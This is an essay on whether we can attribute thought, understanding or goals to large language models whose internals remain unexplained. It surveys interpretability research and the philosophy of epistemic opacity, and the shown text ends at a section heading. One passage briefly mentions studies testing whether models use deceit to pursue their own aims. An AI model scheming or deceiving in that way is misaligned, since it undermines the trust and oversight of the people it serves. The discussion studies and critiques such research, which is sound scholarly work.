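# What we may infer about an AI model's cognition when we cannot explain its internals

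## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Each model has a neural network at its core, which is a very long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose settings come from an automatic training process rather than a designer's plan. Nobody can yet fully explain how a network of this size produces its output. This is usually called opacity. A process is opaque to a person or group that does not know or understand its relevant workings.

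People draw opposite conclusions from our inability to explain a model's internals. Some argue that because nobody knows how the model works, it may well think. Others argue that, for the same reason, nobody is justified in saying that it thinks. A third group holds that opacity isn't evidence either way, and that anyone who wants to know whether a network thinks will have to look for evidence elsewhere.

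### Three positions

The first argument seldom appears in print in such a simple form, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to making it. He has called AI systems a "real and mysterious creature", a phrase The Stack used in a headline. *Should we be afraid of AI?* (Ingram, 2025) reports that Clark is concerned partly because nobody, including the scientists who helped to develop these systems, understands how they do what they do. *AI Development and Consciousness* (Daily Nous, 2025) quotes him as saying that the system is increasingly self-aware and will therefore eventually think for itself about how it might want to be designed. Clark relies on behaviour as well as ignorance, however. He talks of self-awareness because a new Claude model sometimes seemed to act as though it were aware of being a tool.

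A milder version of the argument concludes only that we cannot rule out thought in a model. *Against LLM reductionism* grants that training on next-word prediction shapes what a model produces, but holds that we do not know whether the model actually works by predicting the next word. That seems right, but it is a good deal weaker than the claim that a model may well think.

People slide from the one to the other for psychological reasons. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes a 1948 report in which the mathematician Alan Turing observed that we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence in a thing whose behaviour we can explain and predict, so two people may disagree about whether the same object is intelligent. *Noosemia* (2025) argues that people project minds onto AI because its output makes sense to them but the process behind it does not, and *The Impact of Artificial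 Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes the temptation to see a hidden "pilot" at work. In *The Black Box Myth* (2025), the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio more harshly accuses the industry of presenting its lack of control over its products as a sign of something sublime. These accounts explain why the first argument appeals to people, but they do not refute it, since a belief with a suspicious origin can still be true.

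The philosopher Alex Grzankowski gives a careful version of the second argument in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (2024). He criticises researchers at Microsoft who gave GPT-4 tests modelled on the psychology of intelligence and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, or a crow bends a straw to fish food out of a bottle, we infer intelligence partly from the behaviour and partly from our knowledge that the animal shares an evolutionary history with us and has a brain that resembles ours in relevant ways. We have no such background knowledge about a language model, and it has been trained on much of the internet, so the same score is weaker evidence of intelligence.

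Grzankowski's cautionary case is Clever Hans, the horse who tapped out the answers to sums about a century ago. Investigators questioned Hans with and without blinkers, with and without his handler, and with questioners who did or did not know the answer. Whether the questioner knew the answer turned out to matter, because Hans was reading people's unintended cues and knew no arithmetic. The case supports Grzankowski's point that how a task gets done matters. It also counts a little against him, because the investigators discovered Hans's method through well-chosen behavioural experiments, without looking inside the horse.

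*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) applies the same caution to goals. It examines studies of AI "scheming", which test whether models use deceit to pursue their own aims, and objects that many of these studies describe models in terms of beliefs and preferences that their findings do not justify. Neither work defends the much stronger claim that we must fully explain a network before attributing any mental state to it. Grzankowski thinks that research on models' internals has begun to find real sparks of intelligence.

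Neutrality has fewer declared advocates, though some recent writing leans that way. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) treats "it thinks like us" and "it understands nothing" as opposite errors, and suggests asking which tasks a system reliably performs and what agency we are tacitly ascribing to it. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) say it is premature to dismiss the possibility that models understand, and call for carefully weighing new evidence about their internals. Neutrality also needs an argument, because a long failure to explain something might sometimes be evidence about it, for instance if a simple mechanism would have been found by now.

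### Open to inspection and still unexplained

People can build an AI model and inspect every number in it without knowing how it works, because an automated training process sets those numbers.

A network's behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), which set how strongly each part influences the next. A large model has billions of them or more. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers don't know how to choose good values in advance, so they start with random ones. The network predicts the word that follows a snippet of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more probable. This cycle repeats trillions of times. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the adjustment rule, but not what any weight ends up doing. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by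 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In the Quanta article, Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compares this to growing a tomato plant, which you can water and weed around without knowing how it works.

Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, also contained a great many numbers. But its engineers could have said exactly what each one meant, because they would not have included a part without knowing what it did, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* on the If Anyone Builds It website.

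In a language model the arithmetic is just as explicit. The program cuts the text into fragments and turns each into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Leaving out some rescaling, every layer does the same thing:

new list = old list + what the attention step adds + what the feed-forward step adds

The attention step brings in information from other fragments of the text, and the feed-forward step transforms the list at one position. After the last layer, the program converts the result into a probability for every possible next fragment. Anyone with the weights can follow this procedure and get the model's probabilities, but no term in it stands for Texas, rhyme or lying. If anything in the network represents these, it is in how the billions of values work together, and the procedure is the same whatever those values are.

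So our ignorance about language models is at a particular level of explanation. Keller and Eisenmann borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system covers the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical system that carries out the procedure. For language models, we know the hardware, the matrix multiplications and the training objective, but we still fail to predict many of the abilities that appear. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of somebody who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds. They want to hear about gears, and an answer about quantum fields would be true but useless. Salvaggio's claim that "we know how LLMs work", because they associate words in a vast space of numbers, has a somewhat similar problem. It correctly describes the kind of arithmetic but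 doesn't explain what the arithmetic accomplishes.

It is hard to understand a network by examining its units, or neurons, one at a time, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In a 2023 experiment that Keller and Eisenmann describe, researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation for neurons of the much smaller GPT-2, such as "active for military words", and then checked each explanation against the neuron's real activity. The two correlated at 0.8 or better for more than a thousand neurons, but the explanation failed for the vast majority.

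### Activations, probes, features, circuits

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained network computes by studying its weights and activations. The weights stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the internal numbers the network computes as it processes an input, so they change with every word.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answers "Austin". It could give that answer whether it first identified the state as Texas or had only learned from its training text that Dallas and Austin go together in questions like this.

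A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read a chosen fact off a network's activations. Here they would collect activations from many questions about cities and see whether the probe can recover the state each city is in. If it can, the activations contain that information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers use an intervention, in which they deliberately change the activations and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. If the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step, replacing Texas's pattern with California's should change the answer to Sacramento.

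Researchers call the "pattern" in that sentence a feature. It is a pattern of activity, usually spread over many neurons, that corresponds to one concept and affects what the network does. A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they jointly produce some behaviour. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the Dallas question as his example in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers can therefore say that the model took two steps, which they could not have known from the answer alone.

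### How much researchers say they understand

Successes like this one are real but cover very little. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the British Parliament, that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team for this kind of research, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and a partner at the firm later conceded as much. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts the episode.

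Amodei's essay reports that his company had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model. He suspects that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, so this would be three per cent at most. Researchers had also found few of the millions of circuits he expects. He would still bet strongly on a reliable diagnostic tool, like a brain scan for models, within five to ten years. Nanda is less hopeful about complete understanding. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, excerpted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". His team has since moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards work it can test on practical tasks, as he explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* disputes claims that the larger project is dead, and points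 to circuits that keep getting simpler and more faithful to the network.

The surveys of 2026 describe much the same situation. Keller and Eisenmann find explanations only for a narrow subset of abilities, prompts or neurons. Barez and colleagues say outright that we do not understand how neural networks work, and they give a reason to be cautious about the explanations we do have. In 2023 one group explained how networks solve a task from abstract algebra that they were trained on. In 2024 a second group argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third showed that both had missed something.

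If Anyone Builds It, which treats advanced AI as a mortal danger, estimates that we understand current AI less than a thousandth as well as Deep Blue's builders understood their machine, though it says it did not calculate the figure. The same page gives a good example of progress. A model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce looked for the activations that were strongest on the word "bigger" and found some that they had previously associated with the September 11 attacks, with dates and with Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. The page notes that the same repair would have been trivial in an ordinary five-line program.

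These sources have quite different aims. Amodei sells models, *If Anyone Builds It* warns against building stronger ones, and Salvaggio thinks the companies exploit mystery but still grants that Amodei describes the research problem accurately. Their agreement on the main point, that the explanation is partial, is therefore some evidence for it. They disagree about how small the explained part is and whether the rest will be explained.

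### What an attribution claims

An attribution is a claim that a system has some cognitive property. "It thinks" is too loose to test, so we use two narrower claims instead. As a working definition, a network understands a subject if it has and uses an internal model that captures real regularities of the subject and supports reliable prediction. It has a goal if some internal state represents an outcome and steers behaviour towards that outcome even when circumstances change. Some rival accounts require only the right pattern of behaviour. Consciousness is a separate question, since neither definition mentions experience.

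Whether an attribution is true depends on the system, but whether the system is opaque also depends on the observer. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys the point that a system is opaque to a particular agent at a particular time. Suppose a researcher traces the Dallas circuit on a Friday. The route through Texas was opaque to her on Thursday and no longer is, but no weight in the network has changed, so if the model goes through Texas on Friday, it did so on Thursday too. Similarly, Turing's observer may lose the temptation to call a machine intelligent once he can explain it, even though the machine hasn't changed.

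Opacity could still be relevant, because both of the opposed arguments end in a claim about what we may believe ("it may well", "nobody may say"), and what we may believe depends on what we know. But each argument needs a further premise connecting the difficulty of explaining a thing with the chance that it understands or wants something, or with the kind of evidence that would entitle us to say so. People usually leave that premise unstated.

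To judge it, we first have to settle what is unexplained and to whom, and then what the attribution requires of the model's internals, because the missing explanation may concern parts that make no difference to the attribution. Only then can we usefully ask whether a failure to explain is evidence, whether talk of emergence adds anything, and how much explanation would be enough. We next consider experiments on networks for which researchers know what a correct internal model would look like, then experiments on large language models, for which they do not, and then experiments concerning goals. Finally, we ask what would change if we had a complete explanation.

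## Finding out what is unexplained, and to whom

Philosophers were debating opaque computer programs well before large language models existed. They mostly discussed scientific simulations, which calculate step by step how a system such as a storm or a galaxy changes over time. Their debate is useful here because it separates two meanings of "nobody understands it". Either nobody can check the calculation, or nobody can explain why it came out as it did.

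### Opaque to whom, and when

Paul Humphreys, who started much of this debate, defined two kinds of epistemic opacity in 2009 ("epistemic" means "relating to knowledge"). A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if, at t, X doesn't know every epistemically relevant element of it. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

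Almost anything is opaque to somebody under the first definition. *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of bookbinding, which is opaque to most readers. We learn very little about bookbinding from this. The second definition is much more demanding, because it covers only what no amount of study would make clear. Humphreys thought that simulations meet it, since no human can examine and justify every element of such a long computation.

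Language models seem to meet it too. Schliesser (2026) writes in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps to an output in real time, and that it isn't obvious they could always do so afterwards. One reader of his essay objected that most of us don't know how a refrigerator works either. Schliesser answered that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so it depends on the circumstances. I think another reader put the point better by observing that when a fridge breaks down, experts can usually find the cause, so the owner's ignorance doesn't matter. With a language model, the experts may not be able to find the cause either. They can establish that an output contributed to an accident and still not be confident which instructions or internal states produced it.

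The claim that "nobody knows how it works" should specify who doesn't know what. With the Dallas question, the user sees only the answer, and the engineer who runs the model sees the numbers but not how they produce the answer. A researcher who has traced the circuit knows how the model gets to the answer, but may not know which training documents caused it to learn that circuit. If someone argues from the model's opacity, we should ask which of these people's ignorance the argument relies on.

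### Checking a calculation and understanding it

Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through* that Humphreys's definitions leave it unclear what counts as an epistemically relevant element. If the elements are large, such as the state of the simulated atmosphere on each day, scientists can know them and the simulation isn't opaque. If the elements are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant.

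Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, had already tried to make the idea more exact. They treat a computation as a long argument for its result, and call it opaque to anyone who cannot access and survey every step. Beisbart agrees that this is clearer, but objects that it captures only the well-known difficulty of verifying a program, and that a simulation could remain opaque even if we overcame this difficulty completely.

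His example is a super-scientist called Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. She knows the values of all the variables at one step, and she knows that some variable came out above 1 at the next. She can know all this without understanding why the simulation came out as it did, because she may not know which of the earlier values were the reason, or what would have happened if one of them had been different.

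The same gap appears in real science. One run of HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, predicted that the global average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. In one sense scientists know why, because they know the starting conditions and the model's equations, and have good evidence that the program solves those equations properly. But they would find it extremely hard to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what change would produce 0.32 metres instead. They can change the program and run it again, but that takes a lot of computing, and they will have to do it again for the next such question.

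Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that it is difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He means difficult for average scientists who have built the thing and just used it for the first time. This makes opacity a matter of degree, as San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also holds. (The understanding at issue is a scientist's understanding of a program. Whether a program can itself understand a subject is another matter.)

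This account is more useful for neural networks, because an engineer with a copy of the weights is rather like Susan. The engineer can recompute any step and confirm that the arithmetic is right, but usually can't say which of the billions of numbers mattered, or what the model would have answered if some of them had been different, without changing them and running it again.

### Where the opacity comes from

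A program can also be clear at one level and opaque at another. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm, or general method, a program follows. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that method. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, with the hardware and data used.

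Each kind helps catch different mistakes. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment on telescopes carried by balloons and corrupt the data, and nobody would discover this by reading the code. When cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages, the results disagreed, and the comparison exposed coding errors that their field hadn't known about.

Creel argues that having one kind of transparency doesn't guarantee having another, and neural networks are a good example. Engineers know the training algorithm but not the method the network has learned. In a fairly small image classifier, someone could trace each neuron's response to a new picture and predict the final label, but still not know why the network chose that label or how much each neuron contributed. When people say that a model understands something or has a goal, they are mostly making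 a claim about the learned method, so they lack functional transparency.

Researchers can sometimes learn something about a model's method, such as what it detects, without tracing its individual calculations. Creel describes how Google researchers investigated which features an image classifier used to identify dumbbells. They began with random noise, made small random changes, and kept whichever version the network rated as closer to a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with forearms and biceps attached. The researchers guessed that the network had never been trained on an image of a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

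Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, tests five properties that might make networks hard to understand. He separates *inference-opacity*, where experts can't say on inspection why a network gives the outputs it does, from *training-opacity*, where they can't say how its training data led to its weights. He tests each property by adding it to a model that everyone finds easy to understand and considering whether the model stays easy to understand.

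A decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules, is transparent with three rules but not with a million. Only its size has changed, so size alone can produce inference-opacity. Size doesn't produce training-opacity, because we can still work out any single rule from overall statistics of the data. Training-opacity comes from training in small batches, which makes the final weights depend on the order of the batches. Even a network with only two weights is training-opaque if nobody recorded that order.

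Søgaard rules out the other three possible causes of opacity. Networks use non-linear functions, but so does a tax system that charges a higher rate above some threshold. They compute with continuous quantities, but so do many models that people find easy to understand. Nobody assigned meanings to a network's inner units, but he thinks this does not in itself make the network opaque, since physicists use mass as shorthand for volume times density.

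Søgaard seems too quick to rule out the lack of labels as a source of inference-opacity. He shows that a small model with unlabelled parts can be easy to understand, but the lack of labels may still matter in a large one. Even in a tree with a million rules, each rule is about something with a name, such as colour or shape, and we use those names to summarise the tree. The units in a million-unit network have no such names, so we have nothing to start a summary with. Søgaard admits that he has not proved that size is the only source of inference-opacity.

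On this account, the machine is the source of the opacity, but it is opaque only relative to our limited minds. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that this is incomplete, because some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't arise from any limitation of the agent and would remain if we removed the limitation. The lost order of the training batches may be an example. If the record is gone and the weights don't determine the order, a cleverer observer couldn't recover it either. But even if Alvarado is right, such a process is still opaque to observers, in this case all of them. And a missing record of how a network got its weights is no evidence about whether the network, as it now is, understands anything.

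### Seven billion parameters, and the weather

It helps to see how long these computations are. Consider a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To produce one token, meaning one fragment of text, the program uses each parameter about once: it multiplies some number by the parameter and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, or about 14 billion operations per token. (The true figure is a bit higher, because this leaves out part of the attention step.)

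Someone who did one operation a second, without ever sleeping, would need

14,000,000,000 ÷ 31,557,600 seconds in a year ≈ 444 years

to check a single token. An answer of 300 tokens would take about 133,000 years. Nothing in logic forbids this, but Durán and Formanek sensibly read "impossible" in Humphreys's definition as impossible for human beings with limited time, memory and attention. On that reading, the arithmetic of even a small language model is essentially opaque to all of us.

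Weather simulations also involve too many operations for a person to check by hand. To simulate a storm, modellers treat the air as a continuous fluid, divide it into a grid, and calculate how quantities such as pressure and temperature change in each part of the grid over time. Climate models do much the same thing for longer periods. Beisbart mentions runs of HadCM3 that cover 400 years in half-hour steps, or about seven million steps. He also cites a measurement in which a low-resolution version of the model took around four hours of processor time to simulate one month. Even at a million operations a second, which is far slower than real processors, four hours of processing comes to 14.4 billion operations. A person checking one operation a second without sleeping would need more than four centuries to check that simulated month.

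Yet we know what the climate model is doing. Its modellers took its main equations from physics, and the variable for temperature represents temperature because they defined it that way. Not everything in the model is so well understood. Climate models accumulate what programmers call kludges, which Creel describes as local fixes that make the program work but have no theoretical justification. Some processes, such as cloud formation, are too small for the grid, so modellers replace them with simplified formulas. Still, these are patches to a program whose general method its builders can explain, and nobody thinks it has a mind.

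People do have minds, and they are opaque too. Søgaard imagines a doctor who, by coincidence, has only ever seen sleep apnoea in patients with bushy eyebrows. She then diagnoses it in another man with bushy eyebrows. She may not know whether the eyebrows swayed her, and the patient can't look it up. A network is more open than the doctor in this respect, since one could in principle print out every computation it performs.

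We therefore can't infer whether something thinks from the length of its computation, because extremely long processes that we can't check occur both in things that think and in things that don't. This doesn't show that a language model is like a weather simulation in any other way.

### Trusting what nobody has checked

People seem justified in relying on weather forecasts, at least sometimes. Durán and Formanek defend this kind of trust with a view they call *computational reliabilism*. They adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, which we couldn't say if a bad machine had got lucky. Similarly, researchers may believe a simulation's result if the simulation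 gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if they can't follow its steps.

Of course, one needs some reason to think that the simulation is reliable. Goldman's theory doesn't require anybody to supply one. Durán and Formanek do require it, and they look for reasons outside the computation itself:

- Verification asks whether the program correctly solves the equations that the modellers meant it to solve.
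- Validation asks whether its results match measurements of the real system closely enough for the purpose at hand.
- Robustness analysis asks whether models built in different ways agree.
- The track record covers past successes and failures of the techniques that went into the program.
- Expert judgment helps to decide which assumptions are sensible and which results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider it rather weak when it stands alone.

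They illustrate robustness with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into areas and modelled the travel between them. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The second produced an epidemic 5 to 10 per cent larger, which the researchers could explain by its assumption that people within an area mix evenly. Because the models were structured so differently, their agreement about timing is some reason to believe it, but a weaker one than it might seem, since the researchers gave both models the same starting conditions.

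Critics doubt that outside evidence of this kind is enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several of their objections. John Symons and Jack Horner argue that software fails differently from ordinary measurements. If a thermometer is slightly off, we can take many readings and estimate the error. But a program with many conditional instructions may be right in a million cases and badly wrong the first time it takes an unusual path, and there are far too many paths to test. So a good success rate on a sample may be weaker evidence than we think. Alvarado has more recently argued that to judge whether an instrument is reliable we need to know how and why it fails, which requires looking inside it. Also, if we trust the simulation because of some test, we need a reason to trust the test, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this regress ends.

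These objections limit the view more than they refute it. A long record of good forecasts justifies some trust in tomorrow's forecast, at least if tomorrow is much like the days in the record, but less trust in a forecast for conditions that are new to the program. Durán and Formanek accept something similar about climate science, where validation data are scarce and researchers have to rely more on expert judgment.

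### What carries over to a neural network

Much of this applies to language models. We can test a model on questions whose answers we know and which were not in its training text, record how well it does in use, and ask experts to review its work. If it has correctly named the capitals of thousands of places, we may reasonably believe it about the next one, even though nobody can explain how it produces the answers. Symons and Horner's worry also applies, probably with more force. The model that ranked 9.11 above 9.9 could have got many other comparisons right before that.

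A model's reliability does not justify claims about the process that produced its answer. If a model reliably answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, we have good reason to believe the answer, but not to believe that the model identified Texas as an intermediate step. Computational reliabilism avoids the problem of opacity by leaving the model's internals unexamined, so it can't support conclusions about them.

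We can often justifiably say more about a simulation than about a language model, but only because we knew more to begin with. Verification compares a program with equations that somebody wrote down beforehand. We could verify that the computer running a language model multiplies correctly, but no earlier document sets out how the model is supposed to get from Dallas to Austin. Validation needs a target, such as the actual atmosphere. A language model has one when it answers questions about geography, but not when it helps somebody write a poem. Agreement between language models is also weaker evidence than agreement between simulations. If five language models give the same answer, the answer might be true, or they might all have learned from much the same text.

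So a weather simulation comes with a theory and a target, and a trained network may have neither. The contrast isn't always sharp. Modellers sometimes choose equations partly because their errors cancel those of the computer's approximation, and then it is no longer obvious that the program succeeds because its theory is right. Some climate scientists have also begun to use neural networks for processes too small for the grid, such as those in clouds. In such a hybrid, we can explain the large-scale winds with physics, but we have the same problem explaining the clouds as we had with the language model.

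### From "cannot be checked" to "cannot be understood"

Even if nobody can check a computation step by step, someone may still be able to understand it. People often miss this because they use "opaque" to mean both "impossible to check step by step" and "impossible to understand".

One of Schliesser's readers wrote that, as far as we know, no auditor could map how a language model's outputs came about, however much time the auditor had. Schliesser replied that he wouldn't rule out future developments. The reader's claim is plainly false in one sense, because a complete printout of the computation would be such a map, though a useless one. We want a much shorter account that a person can follow, and we can't tell from the printout's length whether one exists.

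In a well-known example from mathematics, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in the 1970s that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof relies on a computer to check more than a thousand arrangements of regions, which nobody could check by hand in a reasonable time. But the idea is simple. A smallest map that needed five colours would have to contain at least one of those arrangements, and none of them can occur in such a map. One can understand this without having checked a single case, whereas Susan has checked everything and understood little.

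Some processes may have no shorter account, so that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. But we would have to show this for the process in question, and a large number of steps isn't enough to show it. Researchers have found short explanations of some of what models do, such as the route through Texas and the arms on the dumbbells. Explanations like these leave out almost everything, as any summary does, and how much they can leave out depends on what we want to know.

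There are two fairly simple ways to catch the mistake. One is to compare the verbs in the premise and the conclusion. If the premise is about tracing, following or checking, and the conclusion is about understanding or explaining, the argument is missing a step. The other is to replace the language model with a weather simulation and see whether the argument still sounds convincing. It would be absurd to conclude that a weather simulation may well think because nobody can follow its billions of steps. It would be no better to conclude that nobody is entitled to say what it is doing, since meteorologists can tell us that it is simulating a storm.

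One could object that the comparison is unfair, because people wrote the equations for the weather simulation and nobody wrote the method that a language model follows. That is true, and it is a better argument, but it rests on our not knowing the model's method rather than on the number of steps. Whether this matters depends on whether understanding a subject, or having a goal, requires a particular method.

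## Saying what the claim requires of the inside

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's formula, d = ½gt². On one test LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode thinks EQUATION does, because it contains the relation between time and distance, whereas the table only lists results.

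These scientists know and agree on how each program works, so looking inside again won't settle their dispute, which is about what "understands" means. If understanding is just good performance, we can attribute it to a program without knowing anything about its internals. If it is something inside the program that good performance only indicates, our ignorance of the internals matters. How much it matters depends on what the program must have inside it and how reliably good performance indicates that.

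### When behaviour is enough

Interpretationists, such as the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain sufficiently complex behaviour. On this view, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. For example, someone playing against a chess program can expect it to protect its queen, without having seen its code, by treating it as something that wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance.

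This may seem too easy, since one could also say that a stone wants to reach the ground. Dennett's idea of a real pattern helps here. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, takes from him the view that a pattern in some data is real if we can describe it more briefly than by listing the data, and if the description predicts data much better than chance. Freeborn writes the requirement of brevity as

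L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

L(D) is the number of bits needed to list the data, L(H) is the length of a hypothesis about them, and L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to recover the data from the hypothesis. Suppose LOOK-UP's table has 1,000 measurements of 20 bits each, which makes 20,000 bits. If Newton's formula takes 200 bits to write down and correcting each measurement for air resistance takes 5, the formula and corrections take only 5,200 bits, so the pattern is real. Similarly, "it wants to win" plus a list of the program's odd moves is much shorter than a list of all its moves. "The stone wants to reach the ground" saves no bits beyond those already saved by "stones fall".

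This view requires the right kind of pattern in a language model's behaviour, not an explanation of its internals. Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of such a pattern. In games where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses, an early ChatGPT model tended to offer more after it had played the other role. Coding agents, which are language models with access to programming tools, divide a large task into parts, run tests and try again when something fails, so it is natural to say that they want the program to work.

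However, the agent's goal comes from the user's instructions, and a small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variety. But one could attribute almost any behaviour to a hidden goal like pleasing the user. To be a real pattern, this goal would have to predict what the model will say to each user, and do so more briefly than a list of its responses.

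### When something has to be inside

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that to believe it is raining, a system must have an internal state that represents rain and plays the right part in producing its behaviour. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, which usually includes how it combines with other internal states as well as how it responds to inputs and affects outputs. Either neurons or silicon could fill that role. Both groups treat behaviour only as evidence of a mind.

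*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) finds that theories of representation have converged on two main conditions: a state must carry information about something, and the system must use that information. For example, a model completing "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", because "keys" is plural, even though the singular "cabinet" is closer to the verb. A probe can show whether the activations carry the information that the subject is plural, and an intervention can show whether the model uses it. When one group erased this information, the model started choosing the wrong verb forms.

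A representation must also be capable of being wrong. If a state in a frog's brain occurs whenever a fly goes past, and occasionally when a bee does, we want to say that the frog sometimes mistakes a bee for a fly. But if the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Dretske's solution, which Grzankowski adopts, is to look at how the state came to control behavior. For example, an animal might have an internal state that tends to occur when there is fruit overhead. Reaching up when the state occurs gets the animal fed, so over time the state comes to control reaching because it indicates fruit. A state with this history represents fruit, and it is wrong when there is none. Grzankowski thinks training might make a network's states represent things in the same way.

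Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy these conditions and several others, and so have robust internal representations. They leave open whether the representations guide behaviour stably enough to count as beliefs. They also expect the representationalist's question to be easier to settle than the interpretationist's, because we have "perfect internal access" to a model. We have such access in the sense that we can read every number, but Beisbart's super-scientist Susan had the same access to her simulation and still didn't understand it. Researchers still have to use that access to test whether a network has the right states.

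### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that however good a machine's answers are, how it produces them matters to whether it is intelligent. Grzankowski retells his thought experiment. If a conversation has a maximum length, there are only finitely many sensible conversations, and programmers could in principle store them all. Each time somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine could chat convincingly about anything, but it only retrieves lines that somebody else worked out. Block concluded that it has no intelligence.

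Nobody could build this machine. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of different strings of 100 tokens, which is roughly 75 English words, is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10³⁹⁰ strings.

Block needs only the sensible strings, but there are still too many for a model to store. If just ten tokens made sense at each of 100 steps, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ strings, and even with just two there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, or about 10¹¹ bits. That is too small to hold separate entries for even a billionth of a billionth of those 10³⁰ strings.

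We can infer something about a model's internals from its behaviour, even before anyone has explained them. If a model replies sensibly to nearly all of a large and varied sample of new prompts, it would probably reply sensibly to most prompts of that kind, and there are far too many of those for it to have stored a reply to each. It must therefore use the same stored material to answer many different prompts, which is a kind of compression. Millière and Buckner reach a similar conclusion from experiments. Models memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and researchers have found limits on how much they can memorise.

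Compression rules out a pure lookup table, but a system can compress its data without having a model of the subject. Suppose we give LOOK-UP one extra rule: use the nearest entry when there is no exact match. It can now give an answer for any time. Asked about 2.4 seconds, it might return the entry for 2 seconds, about 19.6 metres, when the formula gives about 28.2. The program uses one entry for many questions, but nobody would say that it understands gravity. Freeborn gives the more worrying example of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a superficial feature, such as the background of a photograph. A network that recognises cows by the grass behind them has compressed its data very well, but it has learned about the photographs rather than about cows.

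The arithmetic doesn't refute Block either. He was attacking the view that intelligence consists in behaving in a certain way, and a machine that is only logically possible is enough to challenge that view. His argument is less of a problem for someone who treats good conversation only as evidence of intelligence, because the machine that would make that evidence misleading can't be built.

### Arguing from what we observe

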